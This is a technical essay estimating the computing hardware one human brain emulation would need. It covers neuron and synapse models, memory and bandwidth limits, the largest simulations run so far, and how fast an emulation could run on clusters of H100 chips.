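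All these figures include only the operations in the equations, and real machines need much more capacity. One of the large simulations that Sandberg and Bostrom describe had 22 million six-compartment neurons and 11 billion synapses. It ran on an IBM supercomputer with a nominal 11.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s and took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity. The machine could have done about 6 million operations per synapse in that time, nearly 80 times the 2025 count. Presumably most of that capacity sat idle while processors waited for data.

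### Learning and memory

Neither 2025 model includes long-term plasticity, and Zanichelli and colleagues say the resulting emulations could not form new memories. Their definition of a "minimal brain emulation" requires nearly all the neurons, an accurate wiring map, a variety of cell types, neuron models at least as detailed as point neurons, and activity on the timescale of spikes, but not learning. A program could therefore meet this definition and still be useless for a research project that lasts years.

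Sandberg and Bostrom expect an emulation without synaptic change to be "a severely confused mind, trapped in anterograde amnesia", the inability to form new memories. It might still follow a conversation, because the brain seems to hold a thought briefly in ongoing activity, without changing its synapses. It would also know everything the person knew when scanned. But an emulated researcher who found a flaw in a proof in the morning would forget it by the afternoon.

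Notes would help a little. The researcher could write everything down and read it back, as some people with amnesia do. But after a year of work the notes might take days to read, and the researcher would forget the beginning before reaching the end. Notes also couldn't replace the kind of skill that the olympiad medallist got from months of practice. A frozen copy restarted from the scan each time might be good enough for the short, self-contained task of checking a single argument, but that is a much smaller job than the one proposed.

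Adding plasticity probably increases the arithmetic by a small factor if a simple rule is enough. The best-known rule strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens it when the order is reversed. In its basic form, this rule doesn't reproduce what happens when neurons fire in bursts or at different rates. Better rules depend on several spikes together or on the calcium that enters the synapse.

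Nobody knows whether any of these rules would keep a mind healthy for a year. Researchers have identified about 200 chemicals involved in synaptic plasticity, and lasting memories also require changes in gene activity. Sandberg and Bostrom think that much of this chemistry may be redundant ways of performing a few functions, and that a handful of variables per synapse would cover most of what experimenters observe. If they are wrong, an emulation that learns properly may need parts of levels 6 and 7, which require an infeasible amount of arithmetic.

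Those estimates are probably too high for this purpose, though. Level 6 needs 10^25 operations a second because the program updates every concentration 10,000 times a second, even though gene activity changes over minutes or hours. If everything at that level needed only one update a second, the figure would fall to 10^21. Some chemical processes in neurons take less than a millisecond, so the reduction would be smaller than that, but it could still be several powers of ten.

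Getting the learning rules right will be harder than supplying the computing power to run them. Zanichelli and colleagues note that long-term changes unfold over hours or days and involve chemistry that is difficult to watch in living tissue. A destructive scan can't show how the same synapse changes from one week to the next. Errors in a learning rule would also compound, because each wrong change alters the brain's activity, which then drives the next change. An emulation that seems fine after an hour might therefore be badly wrong after a month.

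### Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15

A much lower number, 10^15 FLOP/s, often comes up in discussions of emulation. It comes from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted the answer for its forecasts of AI progress. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, considered four methods of estimation, and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. One of the methods, which adds up the brain's low-level signalling and learning, gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

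The central figure is 14,000 times lower than the figure for the detailed 2025 model. It is roughly what a program would need if each of 170 trillion synapses received one spike a second and each spike took about six operations, which comes to about 10^15 operations per second. The 2025 model does 80,000 operations per synapse per second because it computes every time step.

But the larger difference is that Carlsmith asks how much arithmetic would be enough to match the brain at tasks, using whatever software does them best. A program could meet that standard by playing chess, proving theorems and writing essays as well as a particular mathematician, and still have none of that person's memories or values. If a pause project needed only something that performs as well as a human, an AI system would do, but AI systems are what the pause restricts.

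The 10^15 figure suggests that most of the arithmetic in a biologically detailed emulation contributes little to thinking, and that a program that needs less arithmetic might exist. But it isn't the amount of arithmetic an emulation needs, so dividing the capped stock by it would not give the number of emulated researchers the stock could run.

### Distillation

Distillation is the usual suggestion for producing that less demanding program. AI developers already use it to make small models that behave like large ones. They run the large model (the teacher) on many inputs, record its outputs, and train the small model (the student) to reproduce them. With a brain, the teacher would be the full emulation and the student would be an artificial neural network that needs far less arithmetic to run.

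How well this works depends on the data available to train the student. A full emulation provides every neuron's activity, tens of billions of spikes a second. If the brain divides into regions with fairly clear inputs and outputs, engineers could replace one region at a time with a trained network and check that the rest still worked as before. Otherwise, they would have to train the student on what the emulated person says and does, which carries far less information.

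A distilled copy could plausibly respond as the person would over the next few seconds or minutes, because the full emulation can generate any number of short examples and testers can compare the two directly. It is much more doubtful that the copy could do so over months. It would also have to learn how the person's responses change with experience, which depends on the plasticity that modellers understand least. Each example of how a year of thinking about a hard problem changes someone requires running the full emulation through such a year. The project would need more than one example, and every run would use the same limited stock of hardware.

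Small errors also matter more over long periods. Suppose a distilled copy reaches the same conclusion as the person 99 times out of 100, and each conclusion influences the next. After a few hundred steps, the copy may hold quite different views from the person's, and it could still sound like the person when defending them.

A student network trained only on behaviour would also be a simulation rather than an emulation. It might still be useful, but the argument that it shares the person's values because it works the way their brain does would no longer apply.

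### Which level is enough

In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most experts favoured levels 4 to 6. Two thought a coarser model might do, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9, even if level 4 or 5 could be enough for later ones. Fiala expected that capturing a particular individual would take at least level 4, and capturing everything a neuron computes would probably take level 6 or finer. The poll was small and is nearly twenty years old, and no experiment since has settled which level is needed.

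The case for emulating the brain at a coarse level relies on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Someone who emulates an old computer can track its ones and zeros and ignore the electric currents in its circuits, because small differences in current don't change the logic. If the brain has a level like that, an emulation can leave out everything below it. Turbulent fluids have no such level, so predicting them in detail requires following the smallest eddies. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is impossible if the brain has no such level either.

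Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses, which is some evidence that behavior is sensitive to small changes in brain activity. This weakens the case for a coarse level of detail less than it seems to, because living brains are noisy and the same person would not behave identically twice. An emulation only has to stay within the range of things the person might have done.

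Genetics gives a stronger reason for caution. Linssen and Koene cite a common variant of the COMT gene that affects how quickly the front of the brain breaks down dopamine and is associated with differences in working memory. They also describe studies of more than 200,000 people that linked hundreds of places in the genome to intelligence, each with a tiny effect. An emulation that got hundreds of small molecular details slightly wrong might therefore think noticeably worse than the original, or differently.

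However, some important details make the brain harder to scan but add almost no arithmetic. If a gene variant makes dopamine last longer, for example, modellers can put a longer duration into the equations instead of simulating the enzyme that breaks it down. The program has to simulate only the chemistry that changes while the person thinks and learns. The hardware estimate depends on how much of the brain's chemistry changes in this way, which is still an open question.

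The 2025 models omit neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine change how large groups of neurons respond, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. An emulation might need either or both. Neuromodulation might add little arithmetic if it's enough to track the level of each chemical in each brain region. Nobody has a good estimate of how much arithmetic glia would add.

On present evidence, 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s is a reasonable starting point for one emulation, before accounting for reductions from better software or the extra arithmetic for long-term plasticity. This figure is a guess about what is sufficient, based on a model its creators call illustrative, and the true requirement could be a hundred times higher.

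### How to find out

Zanichelli and colleagues want to find out how much detail a model needs by testing small animals first. They plan to record the activity of a worm, a larval zebrafish or a fruit fly, map the wiring and molecules of the same individual, and then build models with different amounts of detail to see which behave correctly. Asimov Press reports that the first emulations of fruit flies or fish larvae could arrive within years.

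If a fly model made of point neurons learned to avoid an odour and remembered it the next day, as real flies do, that would be good evidence that level 4 is enough for a fly. A failure would be weaker evidence that it isn't, because modellers couldn't be sure whether the model had too little detail or the wrong settings. Different settings can produce nearly identical activity, so modellers often can't tell from recordings which are right. Nobody has produced a faithful emulation of even the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons and whose wiring researchers have had since 1986.

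Sandberg and Bostrom suggest working from the other direction by building a "gold standard" model at the highest resolution modellers can run, then removing detail until its behaviour changes. This tests the level of detail separately from the quality of the data. Carboncopies, the foundation where Linssen and Koene work, proposes a related test in which teams would try to reconstruct computer-generated brain tissue from simulated scans and compare the result with the original, whose structure is known exactly. But neither method can reveal a process that the modellers didn't know to include.

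Existing tests are very short compared with a research career. In ZAPBench, one of the most advanced, a model receives 10 seconds of activity from over 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish and must predict the next 30 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues also discuss an "embodied Turing test", in which a virtual animal must behave like a real one in a new environment, but this is still mostly a concept. They would like a set of tests that also checks how a model responds when experimenters switch particular neurons on or off. A model that only imitates patterns in the recordings would probably fail such a check.

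Emulations of mammals will be harder to check, because current methods can record only about a million neurons in a mouse, roughly 1% of its brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect coverage of large brains to stay limited for the foreseeable future, so a mouse emulation would have to be judged mainly on its behaviour.

For human emulations, Linssen and Koene propose a battery of tests at several levels. Some would compare the statistics of the network's spikes with those of real brains. Others would be ordinary psychological tests of memory, planning, language and attention, together with questions about personal memories and tests in the person's own field. The emulation should match the original person rather than score highly, so a person with dyslexia should have a dyslexic emulation. They say that no standard battery exists, that nobody has established what score is good enough, and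 that even a comprehensive battery would be necessary but not sufficient.

They also recommend running the first tests immediately after the emulation starts, because waking up as a program could change anyone's personality and goals. That is sensible, but it misses the errors that matter most for a long project. A faulty learning rule might have no visible effect on the first day. By the sixth month, testers could not easily tell its effects from the normal effects of six very strange months, and the original person would no longer be alive for comparison. A project could start several copies from the same scan and check whether they become different from each other, but if they all had the same fault, they might all change in the same way.

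## How many chips one emulation occupies

xAI's Colossus cluster of 100,000 H100s, which Zanichelli and colleagues use as a yardstick, would probably struggle to run even one human brain emulation that needs 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Dividing that figure by an H100's usual advertised speed, about 10^15 operations a second, gives 14,000 chips per emulation, or seven emulations on Colossus. This calculation overstates the cluster's capacity because the advertised speed is for a kind of arithmetic that brain models barely use, and because the chips would spend most of their time waiting for data.

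### Arithmetic, memory and bandwidth

The rated speed comes from the chip's matrix units, circuits that multiply large, full grids of numbers. Language models consist mostly of such multiplications, but brain models don't, because each neuron connects to only a few thousand of the 86 billion others and a grid of all possible connections would be almost all zeros. So an emulation has to use the H100's ordinary arithmetic units, which do 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second. At that speed, one emulation needs about 209,000 chips, the starting figure in the LessWrong memo's appendix.

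Counting by memory gives a smaller number of chips. The memo's estimate is 16 bytes per synapse, apparently three numbers for its current state and one that identifies the neuron it leads to. At that size, 170 trillion synapses take up 2.7 petabytes (2.7 million gigabytes), or the memory of 34,000 H100s at 80 gigabytes each. The neurons add only about 1%, even at a few hundred bytes each.

Counting by bandwidth gives a much larger number. If the program reads all 16 bytes of every synapse 10,000 times a second, it reads about 2.7 × 10^19 bytes a second, and an H100 can read only about 3 × 10^12. One emulation would therefore need about 9 million chips, nearly a quarter of the 40 million H100-equivalents running worldwide, without counting the bandwidth needed to write updated values back. A program that arranges its data well could reuse some of it before fetching more. The memo supposes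 that this might save a factor of ten, which would still leave 900,000 chips.

An emulation needs enough chips to meet all three requirements, so the number it occupies is the largest of the three counts. Bandwidth requires the most chips because chipmakers have improved arithmetic much faster than bandwidth. Every two years, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of 1.6 and bandwidth between chips by a factor of 1.4. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which describes a platform for simulating up to 86 billion neurons, identifies the bottleneck as memory size, memory access and communication rather than computation. In a workshop talk, *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?*, Andregg (2023) similarly warned that estimates often overlook communication.

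### Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives

Nearly all of that traffic is wasted. The calculation so far assumes a clock-driven program, which updates every neuron and synapse at every time step. Cortical neurons fire only about one to five times a second. At one spike a second, a synapse has no spike to process in 9,999 of every 10,000 steps.

An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. It can calculate all the change since the last spike in one step because the synapse's state follows a simple curve between spikes. Suppose a spike has reduced a synapse's resources to 60%, and the shortfall shrinks exponentially with a time constant of 0.8 seconds. If the next spike comes half a second later, the program can calculate directly that the resources have recovered to 1 − 0.4 × e^(−0.5/0.8), or about 79%. A clock-driven program would take 5,000 steps to reach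 the same answer.

By the memo's estimate, each arriving spike takes about 100 operations, most of them to calculate three exponentials. A synapse that receives one spike a second therefore needs 100 operations a second instead of 80,000, a reduction by a factor of 800. At three spikes a second it needs 300, a reduction by a factor of about 270.

The computation for the whole program falls by much less, because the neurons still need updating at every step. The voltages in a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron change continuously, and no simple formula lets the program skip ahead, so the neurons still require 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s. By Zanichelli and colleagues' own figures, the total for a human brain would fall by a factor of only 47 even if the synapses required no computation. That is less than the reduction of several orders of magnitude they expect from event-driven synapses, even with these neurons.

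The synapses take more computing than the operation count suggests, because spikes arrive at scattered places in memory and many have to travel between chips. The memo's estimate includes a factor of three for the scattered access and another factor of two to three for the travel. With both factors at three, the synapses take 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s at one spike a second, and the whole program takes 4.5 × 10^17, about 31 times less than the clock-driven version. At three spikes a second, the saving falls to about 18-fold. The factor for travel is a guess, because the published comparisons cover only networks that fit on one chip. Zanichelli and colleagues also warn that in large, busy networks the work of managing events may cancel much of the gain, and that few GPU programs support event-driven updates yet.

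Event-driven updating helps most with bandwidth. If each arriving spike moves 64 bytes, including reads and writes, the synapses need about 11 petabytes a second at one spike a second. Scattered access typically gets only 10% to 30% of a chip's bandwidth, so this takes between 12,000 and 36,000 H100s. The memo's author concludes that bandwidth is no longer the constraint, but the top of that range is about equal to the number of chips needed for memory. At three spikes a second, the range is 36,000 to 109,000. The chip count therefore depends heavily on the brain's average firing rate, which is not well established. About 80% of human neurons are in the cerebellum, so recordings from the cortex alone can't establish it.

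The memo leaves out the memory traffic for the neurons themselves. Each neuron has five compartments, with at least four changing values in each. Fetching and storing those values at every step would take about 46,000 H100s. But a spike takes time to travel from one neuron to the next, so the program can load a neuron and advance it ten steps before exchanging spikes with the others. That would reduce the number of H100s to about 5,000.

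### Lower precision, learning and pruning

Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 roughly doubles the speed of the ordinary arithmetic units, to 130 trillion operations a second. It also cuts the memory for each synapse from 16 bytes to 10, rather than 8, because the number that identifies the receiving neuron has to stay at full length. A 16-bit number holds only about three significant digits, which is probably enough for a synapse's momentary state but could disrupt slow learning. If a synapse has a strength of 1 and an experience should raise it by 0.0001, the change is lost in rounding, and so is every later change of that size.

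Plasticity therefore has to use longer numbers. By the memo's estimate, it doubles the original 16 bytes, since the program must record things like recent spike timing and calcium levels. If the added 16 bytes keep their full precision, each synapse takes 26 bytes and the whole brain takes 4.4 petabytes, which would fill the memory of 55,000 H100s. The American supercomputer El Capitan could hold that much, since it has over 5.4 petabytes of fast memory.

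Plasticity takes little arithmetic if the program computes it only when spikes arrive, but some rules would also need regular updates. The memo's author suggests that calcium-based rules could run at 100 updates a second and treats the added load as negligible because the chips have spare arithmetic capacity. But reading 26 bytes for every synapse 100 times a second would take the memory bandwidth of about 150,000 H100s. The project would have to store the calcium values separately or find a way to update them only when spikes arrive.

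Pruning would delete weak synapses, saving memory, arithmetic and bandwidth. A minority of synapses are much stronger than the rest, so the weakest half may have little influence on what the brain does next. But nobody has tested pruning on a biologically detailed emulation. A neuron receives thousands of weak inputs, which may matter a lot in combination. New memories may also form at synapses that are now weak, so a pruned emulation might behave normally at first but learn badly.

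The table applies these changes in order, at one spike a second. Each column shows the number of H100s needed to meet one requirement.

| Program | Arithmetic | Memory | Bandwidth for synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock-driven, 32-bit | 209,000 | 34,000 | 9 million |
| Event-driven | 6,700 | 34,000 | 12,000–36,000 |
| Also 16-bit where possible | 3,500 | 21,000 | 12,000–36,000 |
| Also long-term plasticity | 4,700 | 55,000 | 12,000–36,000 |
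| Also without the weakest half of synapses | 3,500 | 28,000 | 6,000–18,000 |
| Or without the weakest four-fifths | 2,800 | 11,000 | 2,400–7,300 |

The memo estimates that one emulation occupies 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, with 20,000 as the central figure. The 40,000 figure assumes no pruning and that the plasticity data shrinks along with everything else, for a total of 3.5 petabytes. Moderate pruning reduces the total to 2 petabytes, and aggressive pruning reduces it to 1. These totals would fill about 44,000, 25,000 and 12,500 chips, so the memo rounds each count down.

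The memo also gives a central figure of 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the arithmetic, which matches the row above that includes plasticity, but its derivation contains two errors that roughly cancel. It doubles the whole total for plasticity, although plasticity adds nothing to the neurons' share, and it counts the benefit of 16-bit numbers twice.

Few of the inputs are measurements:

| Input | Value | Basis |
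|---|---|---|
| Chip speed, memory and bandwidth | As above | Manufacturer's specifications |
| Number of synapses | 170 trillion | Estimate; whole-brain counts are hard to make |
| Operations per arriving spike | 100 | Counted from the equations |
| Average firing rate | 1 per second | Recordings from parts of the brain |
| Cost of scattered memory access | 3 times | Rough allowance |
| Cost of sending spikes between chips | 3 times | Guess |
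| Extra data for plasticity | 16 bytes per synapse | Guess |
| Synapses that pruning can remove | Half to four-fifths | Guess |

The estimates by Zanichelli and colleagues do not include the hardware needed to fit the model to a scanned brain, because that amount varies too much to predict.

### CerebroSim and stored synapses

Several groups have run simulations large enough to test parts of this calculation. The largest, *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. It used simple leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses that never changed. The team thought there was too little biological evidence to set the parameters for plasticity across a whole brain.

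The simulation used 18,432 of LineShine's nodes, each with two processors and a peak of 120.6 trillion FLOP/s. Their combined peak is 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. CerebroSim sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, so its utilisation, the fraction of the peak it achieved, was about 1.1%.

The simulation's speed is unknown. Feng and colleagues report that the main phase took between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds of computing, but not how many seconds of brain activity it covered. They do show that quadrupling the number of nodes, from 4,608 to 18,432, made the whole-brain simulation nearly four times faster.

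CerebroSim can also save memory in a way that an emulation can't. Its wiring comes from brain scans that show only how strongly regions connect, and the program fills in the individual synapses at random. It does this using a starting value called a seed, which always produces the same sequence of random-looking numbers. So when a neuron fires, CerebroSim can regenerate that neuron's synapses, use them and discard them. In a test on a small part of the brain, this reduced memory use to 21.8% of the original.

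No seed or short formula would reproduce a scanned brain's synapses, because their arrangement depends on the person's genes and life history. An emulation therefore has to store each synapse, and if it learns, it has to store the changes too. It could still use CerebroSim's other memory saving, a more compact index that skips empty entries. That index reduced memory use to 65% and doesn't require random wiring.

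Programs that do store every synapse suggest that 16 bytes per synapse is optimistic. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, fitted 2.53 billion synapses onto each 64-gigabyte chip, or 25 bytes per synapse, counting everything else in the chip's memory. At that density, 170 trillion synapses without plasticity would fill the equivalent of 54,000 H100s, almost as many as the table's 55,000 with plasticity. The largest network they ran had 2.59 trillion synapses, wired at random, on 1,024 chips. They leave loading a real wiring map from a file to future work.

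An emulation might fit on fewer chips if it kept its least active synapses in ordinary memory, which is slower. CerebroSim uses both kinds of memory on LineShine, where each node has 64 gigabytes of fast memory and 512 gigabytes of ordinary memory. AI servers have ordinary memory too. Golosio and colleagues tried something similar by moving parts of their index off the GPU, which saved space on the chip but slowed the simulation.

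### The Digital Brain

The best evidence on speed comes from the Digital Brain, a simulation described in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) and based on scans of one team member, Jianfeng Feng. It also has 86 billion simple neurons, and it ran on 14,012 GPUs with 16 gigabytes of memory each. One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to simulate when neurons fired about 7 times a second, 78.8 seconds at 15 times a second and 118.8 seconds at 30. The memo's author quotes only the slowest result, about 1/120 of real time.

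The reported total of 47.8 trillion synapses apparently counts each connection twice, once for each of two receptor types. The simulated neurons have about 1,000 inputs each in the cortex and 100 in the cerebellum, which add up to 23.9 trillion connections. Lu and colleagues kept the number of synapses per neuron low because of limits on memory and communication. They write that real neurons can have as many as 10,000 and that the number significantly affects how a network behaves. This effect is some evidence against heavy pruning, although they thinned their network evenly rather than removing the weakest synapses.

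Golosio and colleagues write that the Digital Brain does not store its synapses, but its own documentation describes a table with the target and strength of every connection. The machine has 224 terabytes of GPU memory, or about 9 bytes per connection, which is just enough for such a table.

If more hardware had made the simulation proportionally faster, running it in real time at 7 spikes a second would have taken about 910,000 of these GPUs. Because they were much weaker than H100s, that equals about 150,000 H100s by arithmetic speed, or about 250,000 by memory bandwidth. The conversion is rough, and better software could greatly reduce the number of chips needed. But the estimate is several times the memo's highest figure, even though the simulated brain had much simpler neurons and a seventh of the connections.

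Raising the firing rate from 7 to 30 spikes a second more than quadruples the number of spikes but less than doubles the running time. A straight line through those two results suggests that the simulation would take nearly 50 seconds per second of brain activity even if no neuron fired. Most of the time apparently goes to work that happens at every step, such as updating neurons and waiting for the slowest machine to finish, and event-driven synapses don't reduce that work.

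### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

The Fugaku run used far more detailed neurons. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) reports that its researchers, with others at the Allen Institute in Seattle, simulated a whole mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. *Fugaku supercomputer powers detailed mouse brain simulation* reports that each second of activity took no more than 32 seconds to simulate. According to Feng and colleagues, the simulation ran on 145,728 nodes at an estimated 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. GeekWire (2025) puts the whole machine's capability at more than 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so the run used a little under 2% of it.

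If the speed and the operation count describe the same run, each neuron took about 2.6 × 10^10 operations per second of activity, compared with about 1.6 × 10^8 for the five-compartment model with its synapses. A human brain simulated as in that run would need between 1.5 × 10^21 and 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, depending on whether one scales by synapses or by neurons. That is more than a hundred times this calculation's starting figure of 1.4 × 10^19, and close to the corrected 2008 estimate for electrophysiology. One emulation would take over 20 million H100s with every ordinary arithmetic unit fully busy. If a working mind needs neurons simulated in this much detail, and nobody finds a way to do it with far less computation, no plausible cap would allow even one emulation.

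### What idle chips would cost

The memo's 20,000 H100s are enough only if the program uses a fair share of their peak speed. An emulation that requires 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s would need about 4,600 chips at full speed, so 20,000 chips would have to reach about 23% utilisation, or perhaps 16% if pruning removes much of the synaptic work. At CerebroSim's 1.1% utilisation, the same emulation would need about 420,000 H100s.

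That comparison is loose, and it probably makes the problem look worse than it is. LineShine's peak is for 64-bit arithmetic on a very different processor, and it may include matrix units, which the H100 figure leaves out. CerebroSim's neurons are so simple that the program does very little arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches. A Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, by contrast, needs about 345 operations per step on a small set of numbers, and a chip can do those operations quickly once it has loaded the numbers. The 6 × 10^17 figure already includes an allowance for scattered memory access, so applying a low utilisation as well partly counts the same delay twice.

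A program with low utilisation can still finish sooner than one with high utilisation. A clock-driven version of CerebroSim that updated every synapse at every step would perform far more operations per second but take longer to finish.

Still, the Fugaku neurons did have Hodgkin–Huxley-style detail, and that run also stayed below 2%. The Digital Brain's neuron equations used less than 0.1% of what its GPUs could have done in the time, even assuming 40 operations per neuron per millisecond, the top of the usual range for such simple neurons. No large brain simulation has come close to 16%. Engineers have spent a decade making AI training efficient on big clusters and have hardly begun on brain models, so a well-funded project could probably improve on these results, though no one knows by how much.

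### Chip counts for the later estimates

The low case below is the memo's optimistic case. The central case keeps all the synapses. It has about 80% more memory than the 4.4 petabytes the synapses need, which leaves room for richer synapses or a higher firing rate, and it assumes software at least twice as efficient as in any of the large runs. The high case assumes no improvement on CerebroSim. The memo's central figure of 20,000 falls near the low end because it depends on untested pruning and a level of utilisation that nobody has reached.

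All three cases assume one emulation with plasticity, running in real time and using the five-compartment model. On H200s, which have more memory, the number of chips needed for memory capacity falls from 55,000 to about 31,000, but better memory doesn't reduce the number needed when the program can't keep the chips' arithmetic units busy.

| Case | H100s per emulation | Synapses kept | Utilisation required |
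|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10,000 | Less than a fifth | Over 25% |
| Central | 100,000 | All | About 5% |
| High | 400,000 | All | About 1% |

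## How fast one emulation can run

Adding chips always lets a project run more copies, but it doesn't always make one copy run faster, because the chips simulating a single brain have to stay synchronized.

### The time available for each step

Each time step covers 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, so at real time the machine has 100 microseconds to compute it and pass on any spikes. At N times real time it has 100/N microseconds, which is 20 microseconds at 5 times real time, 10 at 10 times and 1 at 100 times. At 1,000 times real time it has 0.1 microseconds, in which light travels 30 metres.

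The steps have to run in order, because a neuron's state depends on its state one step earlier and on the spikes that have reached it since. Chips can simulate different neurons at the same time, but no chip can start on the brain's next second until the others have finished the current one.

Longer steps would leave more time to compute each one. Engineers at Manchester designed SpiNNaker, a machine made of many small low-power processors, around steps of one millisecond. According to *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker*, it runs in real time with those steps and has to slow down for shorter ones. But the detailed neurons in this estimate need steps of about 0.1 milliseconds.

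### The memo's estimate of five times real time

According to the LessWrong memo, an emulation could run at up to about five times real time. With 86 billion neurons spread over 20,000 H100s, each chip simulates 4.3 million. Each neuron takes 345 operations per time step, so a chip must do about 1.5 billion operations per step for its neurons. At the H100's peak of 130 trillion 16-bit operations a second, that takes 11 microseconds. At five times real time, each step must finish in 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for synapses and communication. At ten times, each step must finish in 10 microseconds, which is too short for the neuron calculations alone.

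Even five requires 16-bit arithmetic for the neurons, because with 32-bit numbers they take 22 microseconds, which is over the limit of 20. But voltages may need 32-bit numbers, as slow learning does. Near −60 millivolts, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.03 millivolts apart, so a drift of 0.01 millivolts in a step would be lost in rounding. Programmers could reduce the problem by storing each voltage as its difference from a reference voltage, but the memo recommends longer numbers for neurons close to firing.

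A bigger problem is that the 11-microsecond figure holds only if the chips run at peak speed, but neither CerebroSim nor the Fugaku run reached 2% of peak. The table shows the fastest an emulation could run at lower utilisation if the chips had only the neurons to compute.

| Utilisation | Neuron time per step on 20,000 chips | Top speed on 20,000 chips | Top speed on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
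| 100% | 11 microseconds | 8.8 times real time | 44 times |
| 25% | 46 microseconds | 2.2 times | 11 times |
| 10% | 114 microseconds | 0.9 times | 4.4 times |
| 5% | 228 microseconds | 0.4 times | 2.2 times |
| 1% | 1,140 microseconds | 0.09 times | 0.4 times |

At 10% utilisation, which would be very good for a brain simulation, the memo's emulation already runs slower than a living person, and synapses and plasticity slow it further. The memo's total of 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s at real time rises to 3 × 10^18 at a speed-up of five, which exceeds the 2.6 × 10^18 peak of 20,000 H100s.

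Memory bandwidth limits speed at least as much. With the weakest half of the synapses removed, an emulation running at real time needs the bandwidth of 6,000 to 18,000 H100s for its synapses and about 5,000 more for its neurons. On 20,000 chips, it could run at between 0.9 and 1.8 times real time. The memo's central case could therefore perhaps run as fast as a living brain, but not five times as fast.

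### How often chips have to exchange spikes

The memo also assumes that every chip must synchronise with all the others after every step. This is stricter than necessary, because spikes take time to travel. Simulators such as NEST, which many neuroscience groups use, let each machine run independently for the shortest delay in the network before exchanging spikes.

Suppose the shortest delay between neurons on different chips is 1 millisecond. Each chip can then compute ten steps before it needs data from the others, so at N times real time the chips have 1,000/N microseconds between exchanges. The memo says that communication rules out speeds beyond about a hundred times real time, because the chips then have only one microsecond between exchanges, about as long as a message takes. If they exchange data every ten steps instead of every step, they reach that limit at about a thousand times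 real time.

Whether a real brain allows this depends on where its short connections are. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021) gives delays of a fraction of a millisecond between neurons a few micrometres apart and several milliseconds between brain regions. If a project scattered neurons over the chips at random, some connections with very short delays would cross between chips, and the chips would have to exchange spikes at every step. The project would do better to keep neighbouring neurons on the same chip. With 100,000 chips, each would hold 860,000 neurons, about as many as lie under an 11-square-millimetre patch of cortex. Most short connections would stay inside the patch, but neurons near its edge would still have close neighbours on the next chip.

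Adjacent chips could exchange spikes often and distant ones rarely. *neuroAIx-Framework* (Kauth, Stadtmann and colleagues, 2023) describes a small machine that already synchronises only between directly connected boards, so that one slow board doesn't immediately hold up all the rest. CerebroSim uses the delays differently. Delays in its whole-brain model average 76 steps, though the shortest is one step, so Feng and colleagues send the urgent spikes first and use spare network time for those that aren't due yet. This method, which also means each process doesn't have to sort through spikes it doesn't need, raised the program's overall performance by 59% to 262% compared with standard communication routines.

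So the memo is wrong that every chip must wait for every other at each step. A speed-up of ten on 20,000 chips is still not possible, though, because the arithmetic limits the speed.

### Why adding chips eventually stops helping

More chips would reduce the arithmetic each one has to do, but they also have to talk to each other. Zenke and Gerstner (2014), in *Limits to high-speed simulations of spiking neural networks using general-purpose computers*, describe the effect with a simple formula:

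run time = α/n + β⌈log₂ n⌉ + γ(n − 1)/n

Here n is the number of processors, α is the total computing work, β is the delay of one round of messages and γ is the time needed to move the data. The brackets mean rounding up. The logarithm appears because processors can pass on data they have already collected, so the number of processors whose data each one holds doubles with every round. Seventeen rounds are enough for 100,000 processors. As n grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the other two don't.

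A round takes about a microsecond on current hardware. Feng and colleagues measured 1.07 microseconds for a single hop on LineShine's network, and Kauth and colleagues measured about 0.8 microseconds between two of their boards. The table applies the formula to the central case from the chip counts, an emulation that takes 100,000 H100s at 5% utilisation. It assumes that each round takes one microsecond and that utilisation stays at 5% for any number of chips, and it ignores the time to move the data.

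| H100s | Speed with an exchange every step | Speed with an exchange every ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.9 times real time | 1.1 times real time |
| 500,000 | 2.7 times | 4.9 times |
| 1 million | 3.4 times | 8.9 times |
| 2 million | 3.9 times | 15 times |
| 10 million | 4.0 times | 30 times |
| 40 million | 3.8 times | 35 times |

If the chips exchange spikes at every step, the emulation never runs much faster than four times real time, even with every AI chip in the world. If they exchange spikes every ten steps instead, speed rises nearly in proportion to the hardware up to about 500,000 chips. The formula for emulation-years assumed this proportionality, which is why speed cancelled out of it. With two million chips, one emulation runs at 15 times real time, though the same chips could run twenty emulations at about real time.

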